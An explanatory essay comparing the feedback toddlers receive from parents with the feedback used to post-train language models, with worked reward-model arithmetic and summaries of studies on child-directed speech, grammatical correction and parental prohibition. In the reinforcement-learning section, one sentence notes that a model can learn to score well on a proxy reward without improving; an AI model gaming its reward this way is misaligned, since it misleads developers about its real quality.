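# How much feedback a young child receives compared with the feedback used in language model post-training

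## What counts as feedback for a child and for a language model

Feedback is information that reaches a learner about how it has behaved or ought to behave. Young children get it from the people around them, who stop, scold and praise them and occasionally repeat their garbled sentences correctly. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get it from their developers late in training, as example answers, choices between two answers, and numerical rewards. Developers and researchers often compare this late training to bringing up a child. Part of the comparison can be measured, using recordings and observations made in family homes and published accounts of training runs. Which learner gets more feedback depends a good deal on what counts as feedback.

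### Post-training, step by step

A language model is first pre-trained on an enormous body of text, from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At this stage it can continue a text but can do little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2026), gives the example of a large pre-trained model that receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, calendar facts and scraps of web pages.

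Post-training is all the training done after pretraining to shape how the model behaves. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes it as turning a "document generator" into a conversational assistant. The classic recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, is imitation, then the collection of human preferences, then reinforcement learning.

Imitation uses demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and an example answer written by a person or another language model. As in pre-training, the model predicts the answer token by token, and each token adjusts it slightly. Developers leave the prompt out of the adjustment, so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. A 300-word answer therefore provides several hundred small adjustments, but it still makes sense to count it as one demonstration because it was written as one piece.

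Preferences are collected as comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other, so a model can learn from a pair in which both are wrong. Some interfaces let people record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training. Each comparison then carries at most one bit of information, as much as a single yes or no.

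People cannot read every answer a model will produce in training, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a language model with its output changed from text to a single score. The standard way to fit it uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that human choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

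P(a person prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make people's choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, which the reward model scored higher, the penalty is 0.31 and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the person chose B, the penalty is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, about 2.7 times as strongly. A judgment that contradicts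 the reward model therefore changes it more than one that agrees with it, though each counts as one comparison.

In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm changes the language model so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, followed by a reward. The reward is only a proxy for what people wanted, and a model can learn to score well without getting better, so developers usually also penalise it for changing too much from its starting point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the split that causes nearly all the difficulty in counting feedback: episodes with human labels train the reward model, while episodes without them refine the language model's behaviour.

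Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The language model therefore trains on each comparison only once per pass through the data.

Two later developments make feedback less dependent on human effort. With AI-written labels, a language model compares or scores responses, often guided by written principles, so the supply of labels no longer depends on how many people a developer can pay. With checkable rewards, a test replaces the reward model by checking, for example, whether the answer matches the known solution or whether the code runs, so a rollout can be rewarded without any judgment of taste or conduct. The same kind of test can also produce comparisons. Lambert describes mathematical data in which the "chosen" answer is a correct one and the "rejected" answer an incorrect one, so a preference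 dataset may contain no human preferences.

### What a child receives

Several kinds of experience matter for the child, and some of them overlap. The broadest is language heard, which is all speech within earshot, whether or not it is addressed to the child. Most of it is not a response to anything the child did. Its closest counterpart is pre-training text, though some of it also works as demonstration. When a toddler hears her father thank a shopkeeper, she receives an example of good conduct, though an observer is unlikely to record it as one.

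Corrections of speech are a much narrower kind of feedback. When a child says "he goed home", a parent may say that this is wrong or reply with the right form, "yes, he went home". Both replies count as corrections, although only the first is explicit.

An intervention is an occasion when a parent tries to stop what a child is doing or judges it negatively. This definition follows Dahl (2016), *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, which used film of families at home in the children's second year. Observers logged situations, and coders then examined the mother's separate actions in each one, which numbered from 1 to 27. The actions included commands, physical restraint, explanations, distraction and comfort, so even within one situation they were not all reproofs. Counting actions instead of situations could therefore give a very different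 amount of feedback for the same film.

Developmental psychologists also count discipline encounters, a slightly different category. Hoffman (2000), in *From Discipline to Internalization*, defines these as settings in which parents try to change a child's behaviour against the child's will. An encounter begins when the behaviour departs from what the parent wants and ends when the child complies, the parent gives up or something interrupts them. A parent who insists on shoes before going out is in a discipline encounter, but has not necessarily stopped or criticised anything in Dahl's sense. A mother who uses a toy to draw a willing infant away from a staircase has intervened, but this is not a discipline encounter because the infant does not resist. In the study of preschoolers that Hoffman cites, the average encounter took two or three attempts and one took 17, so here too there are more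 signals than occasions.

Praise is a parent's positive verbal response to a child's actions or traits. *Parental praise and children's exploration*, an experiment with parents and children, defines it similarly, as positive evaluations of the child's traits, actions or products. In *You did incredibly well!*, a study of the praise teachers write to pupils, the coders excluded "Keep at it" because it encourages without evaluating. They counted "You did very well! Well done!" as two instances because the evaluations were in separate sentences, so a parent who repeated all their praise this way would double their count.

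### Why people compare the two

The comparison rests on the claim that post-training gives a model standards of conduct, as upbringing does for a child. Turing (1950) proposed something similar before there were language models to train. He attributed the adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, and suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He guessed, as a first approximation, that this would take about as much work as educating a human child.

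Turing's account of rewards and punishments is close to modern reinforcement learning. A punishment makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward makes them more likely. He thought this could be only part of teaching. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate with the pupil, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. A teacher who can also give instructions in language needs far fewer blows. Rewards and punishments are therefore worth counting, but the count leaves out what the pupil learns through language.

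Developers now make this comparison themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It says that shaping a model "has analogies to parents raising a child" but is also quite different, because Anthropic has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and has a commercial incentive that could affect which traits it encourages. Greater influence need not mean more feedback, because a developer also shapes a model by choosing its training text and tasks and deciding when to stop training.

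In economics, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the vocabulary of upbringing to describe a mathematical model. An agent must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. It tracks how often its environment has rewarded each choice in each situation, and with enough experience it settles on the balance that the environment rewards. Brennan, Lo and Zhao call this process socialization when humans supply the rewards. The amount of feedback matters directly in this model, because deeper socialization takes more contrary experience to reverse if the agent forgets nothing. But the result concerns an idealised learner that keeps explicit counts of rewards. The researchers tried similar ideas on small neural networks and do not claim that the same mechanism governs deployed language models.

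In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) support the idea of raising a model but deny that post-training does this. They argue that a model acquires most of its skills, and whatever values its text happens to contain, during pre-training, and they call alignment added afterwards "lipstick on a pig". They propose rewriting the pre-training text as the first-person experience of a learner among teachers and family, with values present from the first token. They report no experiment showing that this would produce a better model, but their point about timing is persuasive. A child of fourteen months meets prohibitions while still learning to talk, whereas a model is typically trained on its first comparison of responses after reading more than any person could. If they are right, counting post-training signals is the wrong way to measure a model's upbringing,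 and the comparison with a child should include language heard as well as interventions and praise.

### Three ways of counting

"Amount of feedback" can mean at least three things, and each has its own counting rule.

A human judgment is a single evaluation or demonstration by a person. A mother who says "no" three times about the same cup has made one judgment, as has a person who marks one answer as better than another. Labels from an AI model and results from automatic tests do not count as human judgments.

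Each reward, correction or example the learner receives is one delivered signal, even if many of them come from a few human judgments. A child who hears "no" three times has received three signals. For a language model, every rollout that receives a reward counts, whether the reward came from a person, a reward model or a test. Some systems score each step of the reasoning, so one rollout can deliver several signals.

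The number of distinct situations covered is the number of different occasions on which feedback arrived. These occasions are prompts for a model and, for a child, episodes of the kind that Dahl and Hoffman describe. Twenty answers to one prompt cover one situation. Two climbs onto the same sofa on different days count as two, and so do two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, so the figure is an upper limit on variety.

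A hypothetical example shows how much counts of feedback can differ. Suppose people make 1,000 comparisons, each on a different prompt, and developers fit a reward model to them. The language model then writes 20 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, including the original 1,000, and the reward model scores all 100,000 answers. Suppose also that a parent steps in 12 times per afternoon, giving a child one verdict each time, and takes 30 separate actions per afternoon to do this. After 100 such afternoons, the parent has given 1,200 verdicts through 3,000 actions, while the language model's training has used 1,000 human comparisons and 100,000 reward model scores.

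| Counting rule | Invented training run | Invented child |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Delivered signals | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Distinct situations covered | 5,000 | 1,200 |

The child receives slightly more human judgments than the model, 1,200 compared with 1,000. The model receives 33 times as many delivered signals, and its feedback covers about four times as many situations. These figures are all correct, but it would be a mistake to compare the child's 1,200 judgments with the model's 100,000 rewards, because all of those rewards are based on 1,000 human choices. The number of signals a parent gives stays within a small multiple of the number of judgments, since someone has to be present to deliver each signal. A reward model can score responses without a person present, so developers could double the 100,000 scores overnight without collecting any more human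 choices.

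## Recordings of the language children hear and of replies to their mistakes in speech

By the age of five, a child has heard roughly six million to sixty million words. Most of these are the counterpart of pre-training text rather than feedback, but they include any corrections of the child's speech. The words are fairly easy to count, but finding the corrections is much harder because someone has to work out what people actually said.

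### How a day of talk becomes a number

Most recent estimates use recordings from a small device that a child wears all day in a pocket sewn into their clothing. It records everyone within earshot, and families get used to it. The best-known system, LENA, includes software that estimates who is speaking at each moment and counts the adults' words or vocalizations.

*Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen, 2026) explains why the software counts words without identifying them. Speech on these recordings is on average only 0 to 10 decibels louder than the background noise, where 0 means equally loud. Kocharov and colleagues ran Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on samples from four collections of English recordings and compared its output with human transcripts. The word error rate, which is the number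 of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, averaged 51% over all the speech. They then trained a second program to predict which utterances Whisper would transcribe well. It kept 30% of the speech, for which the average error rate was 16% and at least half the utterances had no errors.

Kocharov and colleagues excluded utterances shorter than 0.3 seconds, about 5% of the total, because Whisper was so unreliable on them. Most were words like "yeah" and "okay". A curt "no" can be about as short, so counting feedback with this method may miss some of the most common reproofs a toddler hears.

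To learn what people said, researchers therefore still depend on human transcribers, who can only cover samples. In the four collections, annotators transcribed fifteen randomly chosen two-minute clips from each selected recording, which is half an hour out of a whole day. Researchers then estimate totals for a month or a year by multiplying words per hour by waking hours per day and by the number of days, so an hourly rate that is 20% too high makes a five-year total 20% too high.

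Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, checked the automatic counts from LENA and an open-source alternative against human annotation and found a median correlation of 0.74, which is respectable for research on infants. But the correlation shows only that the software tends to give higher counts to recordings in which annotators hear more talk. Software that reported exactly twice the true count would still correlate perfectly with it, so the correlation is little evidence that the totals are accurate.

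Estimates of how much speech children hear can depend more on the definition of "heard" than on the software. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, analysed all-day recordings of 24 young children in lowland Bolivia. They first counted only speech that was near and clear. Adding overlapping speech, background speech and vocal sounds that are not language made the count four times as large.

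### From hourly rates to millions of words

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts a "soft upper bound" of about one million words a month on the language produced around a child, and a lower bound of about 100,000 for children who grow up with much less talk around them. Over 60 months, these rates give totals of 60 million and 6 million words.

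If a child is awake for 12 hours a day, a million words a month is about 2,800 words an hour. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that is 18 or 19 minutes of talk an hour. The lower bound is about 280 words an hour, or less than two minutes of talk.

Frank extends the same rates to adulthood and estimates that a person has heard between 30 million and 200 million words by age 20, and that a keen reader may have taken in 400 million, counting books. He compares these totals with the 500 billion tokens of text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and the trillion used to train Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 2022 model. Tokens and words are not quite equivalent, but this hardly matters when the totals differ by three to five orders of magnitude.

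Estimates of how much language children hear have changed little in later work. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate that a child in the United States hears under 100 million words by the start of adolescence. Spread over 12 years, that is less than 700,000 words a month, well within Frank's range. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, use 10 million to 100 million words for early development. Models, however, are now trained on more text. Wilcox and colleagues give a figure of 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. That is 15 times the Chinchilla figure.

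Frank offers three possible reasons why children manage with so much less. Evolution may have given them some innate knowledge, they see and touch what people are talking about, and they take part in many of the conversations they hear. The last reason bears directly on feedback, because an adult talking with a toddler keeps adjusting to what the toddler has just said or done, whereas nobody wrote a model's pre-training text in response to the model. Frank suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback gives models a little of this interaction, and that it probably explains why ChatGPT responds appropriately in conversation. He does not try to measure how much of the gap each reason explains.

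### How much the amount varies between children

Frank's upper bound is ten times the lower one, so it matters why some children hear more than others. Bergelson and colleagues have the largest body of evidence on this, with 40,933 hours of LENA recordings pooled from 18 collections. The recordings cover 1,001 children aged 2 to 48 months in 12 countries. Their families included city dwellers, subsistence farmers and people who both farm and forage, and their mothers' education ranged from none to advanced degrees. To guard against chance findings, the researchers explored the data of 264 children, registered their hypotheses, and then tested them on the remaining 737.

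The recordings were used to count adult and child vocalizations per hour, with the child's including anything from a babble to a sentence but not crying or laughter. Children produced 66 more vocalizations an hour with each year of age. For every 100 extra adult vocalizations an hour, children produced 27 more, and this difference grew as they got older. Adult talk may lead children to talk more, but talkative children may also draw more speech out of adults, or talkative parents may pass on a disposition to talk.

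Bergelson and colleagues found that the child's gender, the mother's education and the number of languages at home did not detectably predict how much adults talked. The result for mother's education appears to conflict with Hart and Risley (1995), whose home observations suggested that children of professional parents heard three times as many words as children in families on welfare. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Hart and Risley counted words addressed to the child, while Bergelson and colleagues counted all nearby adult talk. The child's age did not predict adult talk either, which lends some support to Frank's method of multiplying one monthly rate across the early years.

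LENA cannot reliably separate speech addressed to the child from speech the child overhears, so researchers have to code this distinction by hand. Those who have done so have found large differences between communities in how much speech is addressed to children.

The Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia, have one of the lowest known rates of speech to young children. *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) relied on observers instead of recordings. The observers sat near a cluster of households for two or three hours and noted every half hour what each person was doing, which produced 43,903 observations across six villages. From the share of observations in which someone was talking to a child, the researchers estimated that children under four received less than one minute of one-to-one speech per daylight hour.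 The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because observers noted at most two activities per person, so a passing remark could go unrecorded, and speech to a group did not count as speech to the child. The observers were not studying language in particular, though, so families had little reason to talk more for their benefit.

In recordings from other small-scale societies, children hear three to four minutes of speech addressed to them per hour. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) give the figures for the Tseltal, a Maya people of southern Mexico, in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports new measurements for Shipibo-Konibo children in Peru and earlier ones for speakers of Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea.

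| Community | Speech directed to the child (minutes per hour) | Surrounding speech (minutes per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane, under 4 years | under 1 | not estimated on this scale |
| Yélî Dnye | 3.1 | 35.9 |
| Tseltal, under 3 years | 3.6 | 21.1 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 3.9 | 16.3 |

Comparable estimates of directed speech for the United States and Canada are at least three times the Tseltal figure. The gap can be wider in infancy. Cristia and colleagues report filmed observations in which 13-month-old Maya children heard 55 utterances an hour addressed to them, while 14-month-olds in Chicago heard 605. By about two and a half years of age, the figures were 209 and 970, so the ratio had fallen from eleven to about five.

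Even in North America, directed speech may be the smaller part of what a child hears. The Chicago toddlers heard more speech addressed to them than to others, but there were few of them and they were filmed. Parents who know they are being filmed may well talk to their child more than usual. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* compared groups in North America and elsewhere, and in every group children heard more speech between adults than speech meant for them.

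Counting overheard speech can move a child from one end of Frank's range to the other. If people speak at 150 words a minute and a child is awake 12 hours a day, the speech directed at a Tseltal child comes to about 200,000 words a month, not far above the lower bound. Adding overheard speech brings the total to about 1.3 million, which is past the upper bound.

There is good reason to include at least some overheard speech. Foushee and Srinivasan showed 21 Tseltal infants, on average 11 months old, pairs of pictures while the caregiver named one of them. On average, infants looked at a picture for a larger share of the time when the caregiver named it than when the caregiver named the other one. This was true for all eight pairs of nouns and for 17 of the 21 infants. The infants might have learned these nouns from the few minutes an hour that people spoke to them, so the researchers also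 tested the respectful titles that Tseltal adults use to greet one another, which nobody addresses to an infant. They again found evidence that the infants knew the words. The sample is small, but it is hard to explain how the infants could have learned those titles except by overhearing them.

Foushee and Srinivasan also relay ethnographers' observation that when Tseltal caregivers do speak to infants, it may be mainly to control them, with short commands such as "don't cry" or "go to sleep". A child who hears very little directed speech could therefore still hear a fair number of reproofs, so total words are a poor guide to the amount of feedback.

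### Models trained on a child's share of words

Children seem to learn a language from tens of millions of words, and language models can be trained on a similar amount. In the BabyLM Challenge, which Wilcox and colleagues organised and first held in 2023, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words. The best entries came within a few percentage points of human performance at judging which sentences are grammatical. Their training methods were often nothing like a child's experience, and all of them learned English, so the result shows what can be learned from that much text but doesn't show how children learn from it.

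Feng and colleagues worked at a smaller scale, training models on the speech of individual families. They used transcripts from 20 English-speaking homes in BabyView, a collection of videos filmed from the point of view of children aged 6 to 36 months. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to about 725,000 tokens and totaled 2.8 million. The researchers trained one model per family, others on mixtures of families, and one on all the transcripts combined.

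They then tested the models on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, so guessing would score 50%. With a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the single-family models averaged 55%. The largest family's model scored 58%, and the model trained on all 20 families scored 67%. On tests of knowledge about the world, even the 20-family model scored almost exactly 50%. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families differed by several points, so the number of words was not the only thing that affected the scores.

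The low scores may partly reflect small datasets and transcription errors. At Frank's upper rate, the largest family's transcript is less than a month of talk, and all 20 together are about three months. Even CHILDES, the main archive of transcribed conversations with children, holds only about 29 million words of English, collected from many different studies. The BabyView transcripts came from Whisper, which got half the words wrong on unselected all-day audio in tests by Kocharov and colleagues. The BabyView sound may be better, but some of the text these models learned from was probably garbled.

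Grammar seems to be the part of language that a model can learn from relatively few words. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-like amounts of text produce at best incoherent autocompletion and cannot pick up a new task from a request. The work on small models does not overturn that, but it does show that a learner can acquire much of grammar from examples alone. Nobody told these models during training that a sentence they had produced was wrong, which is relevant to a much older argument about the role of correction in how children learn grammar.

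### What parents do when a child's sentence is wrong

Linguists use the term "negative evidence" for information about which sentences are not possible in a language. MacWhinney (2004) traces its importance to a 1967 mathematical analysis by Gold, which compared a learner who hears only correct sentences with one who can ask an infallible informant whether any sentence is grammatical. Gold proved that some classes of language can be learned with the informant but not from correct sentences alone. A child who says both "went" and "goed" illustrates the difficulty. Each "went" she hears confirms that "went" is allowed, but no number of them strictly proves that "goed" is not. So if parents do not act as informants, something else has to rule out "goed".

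Brown and Hanlon (1970) studied transcripts of three American children and their parents to see whether the parents' replies told the children which sentences were ungrammatical. They compared the replies to well-formed and badly formed sentences and found that approval and disapproval depended on whether the sentence was true and hardly at all on its grammar. When Eve said of her mother "He a girl", her mother agreed. When Sarah said "There's the animal farmhouse", which is grammatical, her mother told her no, because the building was a lighthouse. The parents also understood badly formed sentences about as well as well-formed ones, so the children had little need to correct their grammar to be understood.

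Explicit correction is uncommon and can fail completely. In an exchange that McNeill published in 1966, a boy complained, "Nobody don't like me," and his mother corrected the verb eight times. After the last correction, he noticed a difference and changed his sentence to "Nobody don't likes me."

In the 1980s researchers began to count less obvious replies, such as repetitions and questions. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984) recorded 40 mothers with children aged two to five and confirmed that explicit approval did not depend on whether the child's sentence was grammatical. But mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 21% of their children's badly formed sentences, often with the error corrected, and about 12% of the well-formed ones. The difference disappeared with older children. Demetras, Post and Snow (1986) found that parents in four families with two-year-olds tended to follow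 a well-formed sentence by repeating it exactly or carrying on with the conversation, and a badly formed one by asking what the child meant.

These differences are real, but a child would have trouble using them. Suppose a two-year-old says 100 badly formed and 100 well-formed sentences. At the rates Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found, the mother repeats 21 of the badly formed sentences and 12 of the well-formed ones. A child who treated every repetition as a sign of error would be wrong 12 times out of 33, and would get no sign for 79 of the 100 mistakes. This is why researchers call such replies noisy feedback.

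Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied a more informative reply, the reformulation, in which an adult says what the child seems to have meant in the conventional form, often to check the meaning. The child can then compare the two versions. Chouinard and Clark followed five children from age two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated sentences without errors. They reformulated errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and sentence structure at similar rates, and reformulated more often for the younger children, who made more mistakes.

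The children also appeared to notice the reformulations. Some repeated the corrected element in their next turn, some acknowledged it with "yeah" or "uh-huh", and some took up new information the adult had added. They also objected when the adult had misunderstood them. Such an objection is good evidence that a child is comparing the adult's version with what she meant, but weaker evidence that she will use the correct form, such as "went", a week later. Five children, all from families willing to be recorded for years, are also a narrow basis for a claim about children in general. Tsimane and Tseltal infants, for example, probably receive few reformulations because adults address them so little.

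### Eighty-five repetitions

The best-known argument against the usefulness of noisy feedback comes from *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (Marcus, 1993). Marcus calculated that a child would have to say the same sentence, word for word, at least 85 times before the parents' replies showed with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical.

A simplified version with the mothers' repetition rates shows why the number is so large. Suppose a child starts with no idea whether a sentence is right. If her mother repeats it, the odds that it was wrong rise by a factor of 0.21 / 0.12, or 1.75. If her mother does not repeat it, they fall by a factor of 0.79 / 0.88, or about 0.90. For a sentence that really is wrong, the average change in the logarithm of the odds after each attempt is

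0.21 × ln(0.21 / 0.12) + 0.79 × ln(0.79 / 0.88) ≈ 0.032

To be 95% sure, the child needs odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94. Dividing 2.94 by 0.032 gives roughly 90 attempts at the same sentence, and toddlers don't repeat a sentence that many times to test it. Both this calculation and Marcus's own give a high number because parents treat right and wrong sentences almost alike, so each reply provides only a small fraction of a bit.

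Marcus also objected that no type of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all kinds of error, yet practically all children stop making these errors. He added that part of the pattern may be an artefact of how researchers sort replies. Parents speak grammatically nearly all the time, so when they repeat a child's sentence exactly, that sentence is usually grammatical, whether or not they are reacting to grammar. He concluded that children must have internal means of unlearning their errors.

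This is a persuasive argument that children do not *need* corrections, but a much weaker one that corrections do not *help*. The figure of 85 applies only if the child keeps a separate tally for every sentence. A child who is unsure about "goed" can pool the replies to every sentence that contains it, and one who says it ten times a day would collect 85 replies in less than nine days. The calculation also counts each reply only as a signal of right or wrong, although a reformulation contains the right answer. The objection about universality is limited in the same way. Feedback that some children never receive cannot be necessary, but it can still speed up learning for those who get it.

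The evidence that corrections speed up learning is mixed. The responses Chouinard and Clark recorded suggest that children use reformulations at least in the moment. But researchers who tracked two common errors over longer periods found that parents' recasts, replies that repeat a child's sentence in corrected form, tended to precede less grammatical speech, the opposite of what one would expect if recasts worked as corrections. These replies seem to be one useful cue among several, none of which is decisive.

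Children may also get negative evidence without any reply to their mistakes. Ramscar et al. (2013) argue that a child learns when a word she expects fails to appear. A child who has picked up the regular plural partly expects to hear "mouses" when someone points at two mice. When she hears "mice" instead, that expectation weakens a little. A language model learns in a broadly similar way in pre-training, because raising the probability of the token that came next lowers the probability of the others, including the wrong ones the model had favoured. On this account, ordinary conversation continually gives children small corrections that nobody intends, and an observer counting parents' replies would record none of them.

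## Home observations of prohibition, discipline and praise

Parents correct a toddler's behaviour many times an hour, though they seldom correct her grammar. Researchers observing families at home counted roughly 5 to 11 prohibitions, about 30 commands and 5 to 32 encouraging remarks an hour. These figures vary partly because families differ and partly because researchers chose to count different things.

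### One intervention every six minutes

Dahl provides the most detailed count of interventions, from 26 families in a metropolitan area of the western United States. An observer spent two and a half hours in each home when the child was about 14 months old, and returned to most homes at 19 and 24 months. Four families dropped out during the study, leaving 72 visits and 180 hours of observation.

The observer filmed the child from a distance and logged each intervention on a handheld device. Assistants who did not know the study's hypotheses later coded the film. Typically, the reason for 30 to 40% of the interventions was unclear from the film, for example when a mother stopped her child from opening a cabinet and the observer did not know what was inside. The observer phoned the mother to ask about these cases.

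The final count was 1,861 situations, or 10.3 an hour. It excludes a further 6% or so that fitted none of the study's three main categories, such as quarrels over who owned a toy. Including them raises the rate to about 11 an hour. The observers probably missed some events too. New observers trained until they logged 80% of what the main observer logged, so one who only just met that standard would miss one in five of those events.

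Three quarters of the mothers' separate actions were among the first five in a situation, so the average situation contained at most about seven actions. Mothers therefore delivered between 10 and 70 signals an hour, depending on how often they had to repeat themselves.

Most of the interventions had little to do with morality. Inconvenience, such as spilled food or a breakable object in the child's hands, accounted for 56%, the child's own safety for 37.6%, and harm to someone else for only 6.4%. There were 120 situations involving harm to others in 180 hours, or one every hour and a half. Parents were the target in 40% of them, siblings in 43% and pets in 17%. Five of the 26 children were never recorded harming others during the visits.

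If post-training is meant to resemble the moral part of an upbringing, the relevant rate is closer to 0.7 an hour than to 10.3. The larger figure is still relevant, because developers also train models on matters of convenience, such as the length and layout of an answer.

### What comes with a "no"

Mothers gave a reason in 41% of the situations, or about four times an hour. Among the interventions they explained, they mentioned the harm in 63% of those over harm to others, and harm to the child in 44% of those over safety. In those over inconvenience, they mentioned mess or damage 25% of the time and gave a miscellaneous reason, such as that the family was about to leave for Grandpa's house, 45% of the time.

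A child who understood these explanations could learn what sort of rule she had broken as well as that she had broken one. Turing thought a teacher could provide this extra information through language. A 14-month-old may not understand much of it, though. Dahl cites earlier research in which infants early in the second year understood only 30 to 40% of requests for objects.

Mothers also varied how firmly they insisted, which even a child who missed the words might notice:

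| | Harm to others | Child's safety | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical share of the mother's actions | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Direct orders as a share of commands | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother compromised or gave in | 2.5% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Mother softened the message when the child was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Child complied at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

An example of a direct order is "put the scissors down", as opposed to "do you want to give me the scissors?" Softening includes comfort, endearments and acknowledging what the child wanted. Mothers were firmest about harm to others, although coders judged that the safety situations risked more serious injury. Not every mother followed these average patterns, and only 43% were more likely to use physical means in response to harm to others than in response to the other two kinds of misbehaviour.

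A simple count gives each of the 1,861 situations the same weight, so it probably understates how much children learned from the rarer prohibitions. Post-training comparisons lose similar information when developers reduce a graded preference to a plain choice. Developers can keep the grades, but someone counting interventions from film has to infer how strong each one was from tone, force and persistence.

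Parental prohibition also differs from reinforcement learning in its timing. Mothers usually stepped in before the child had finished. The first intervention came after a completed act in only 7% of safety situations and 10% of inconvenience situations, but in 33% of those involving harm to others, because acts such as biting are hard to anticipate. A language model normally completes a rollout before it receives a reward, whereas much parental prohibition stops an attempt partway, so the child never sees how it would have ended.

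Mothers used distraction in about 17% of situations when the children were 14 months old but only 7% at 24 months. Over the same period, the share of situations in which the child protested rose from 1% to 12%. The same hourly rate of feedback may therefore correspond to rather different kinds of exchange at different ages.

The figure of 10.3 probably does not apply to every hour of a child's day. Every child in the study had an older sibling under eight at home during the visits, and every visit included a mealtime. These requirements made the homes easier to compare, but they probably also raised the rate, because they gave the child chances to hit a sibling or spill food. But a mother watching two children may also miss things that the mother of an only child would stop.

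The families were also unusually well educated (77% of caregivers had a college degree) and had previously told the University of California, Berkeley, that they were interested in taking part in research. Their homes may also have differed in practical ways, such as childproofing. Parents who install a stair gate and lock the cupboards have fewer occasions to say no, even with the same standards as their neighbours.

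### The six-to-nine-minute rule

People usually credit Hoffman with the best-known figure for discipline, which is one encounter every six to nine minutes between the ages of two and ten, or 6.7 to 10 an hour. A blog post called *empathic education* (2011) repeats this figure without naming a study, alongside a lower rate of one every 11 minutes, or 5.5 an hour, for children aged 12 to 15 months.

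Hoffman argued that guilt and the moral motives that restrain selfishness originate in discipline encounters, especially those in which a child has harmed someone. Parents also show affection, play, explain the world and set an example, so he had to justify singling out discipline, and the first reason he gave was that it happens so often. The evidence his 2000 book cites for what happens within an encounter consists of his own 1963 study of preschoolers and a 1980 study by Schaffer and Crook.

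Other research from that period had similar limits. Minton, Kagan and Levine (1971), in *Maternal Control and Obedience in the Two-Year-Old*, observed 90 children at home with their mothers, twice each. That is a large sample for home observation, but all the children were 27 months old, firstborn and white. The observers mostly saw mothers prohibiting mild misdemeanours, which fits Dahl's finding that inconvenience is the most common reason for intervening. A study of this kind can support a rate for two-year-olds but not for ten-year-olds, who spend much of the day at school and out of their parents' sight, so the rule is least plausible at the upper end of its age range.

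For toddlers, the rule seems about right. A discipline encounter requires a child to resist, so encounters should be less common than interventions. In Dahl's study, averaging over the three kinds of misbehaviour, children did not stop at once in about 55% of situations. That is 5.7 situations an hour, or one every 10 or 11 minutes, which is close to the blog post's rate for children of 12 to 15 months and a little below the rule for older children. The match is only approximate, because a child who carries on climbing may not have understood the instruction, and one who stops may do so very unwillingly.

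The two sources are also reasonably consistent on obedience. Hoffman reports that children had complied by the end of more than 80% of encounters, which is compatible with fewer than half complying at the first attempt. If each encounter involved two or three attempts, an hour with eight encounters would contain around 20 attempts at discipline.

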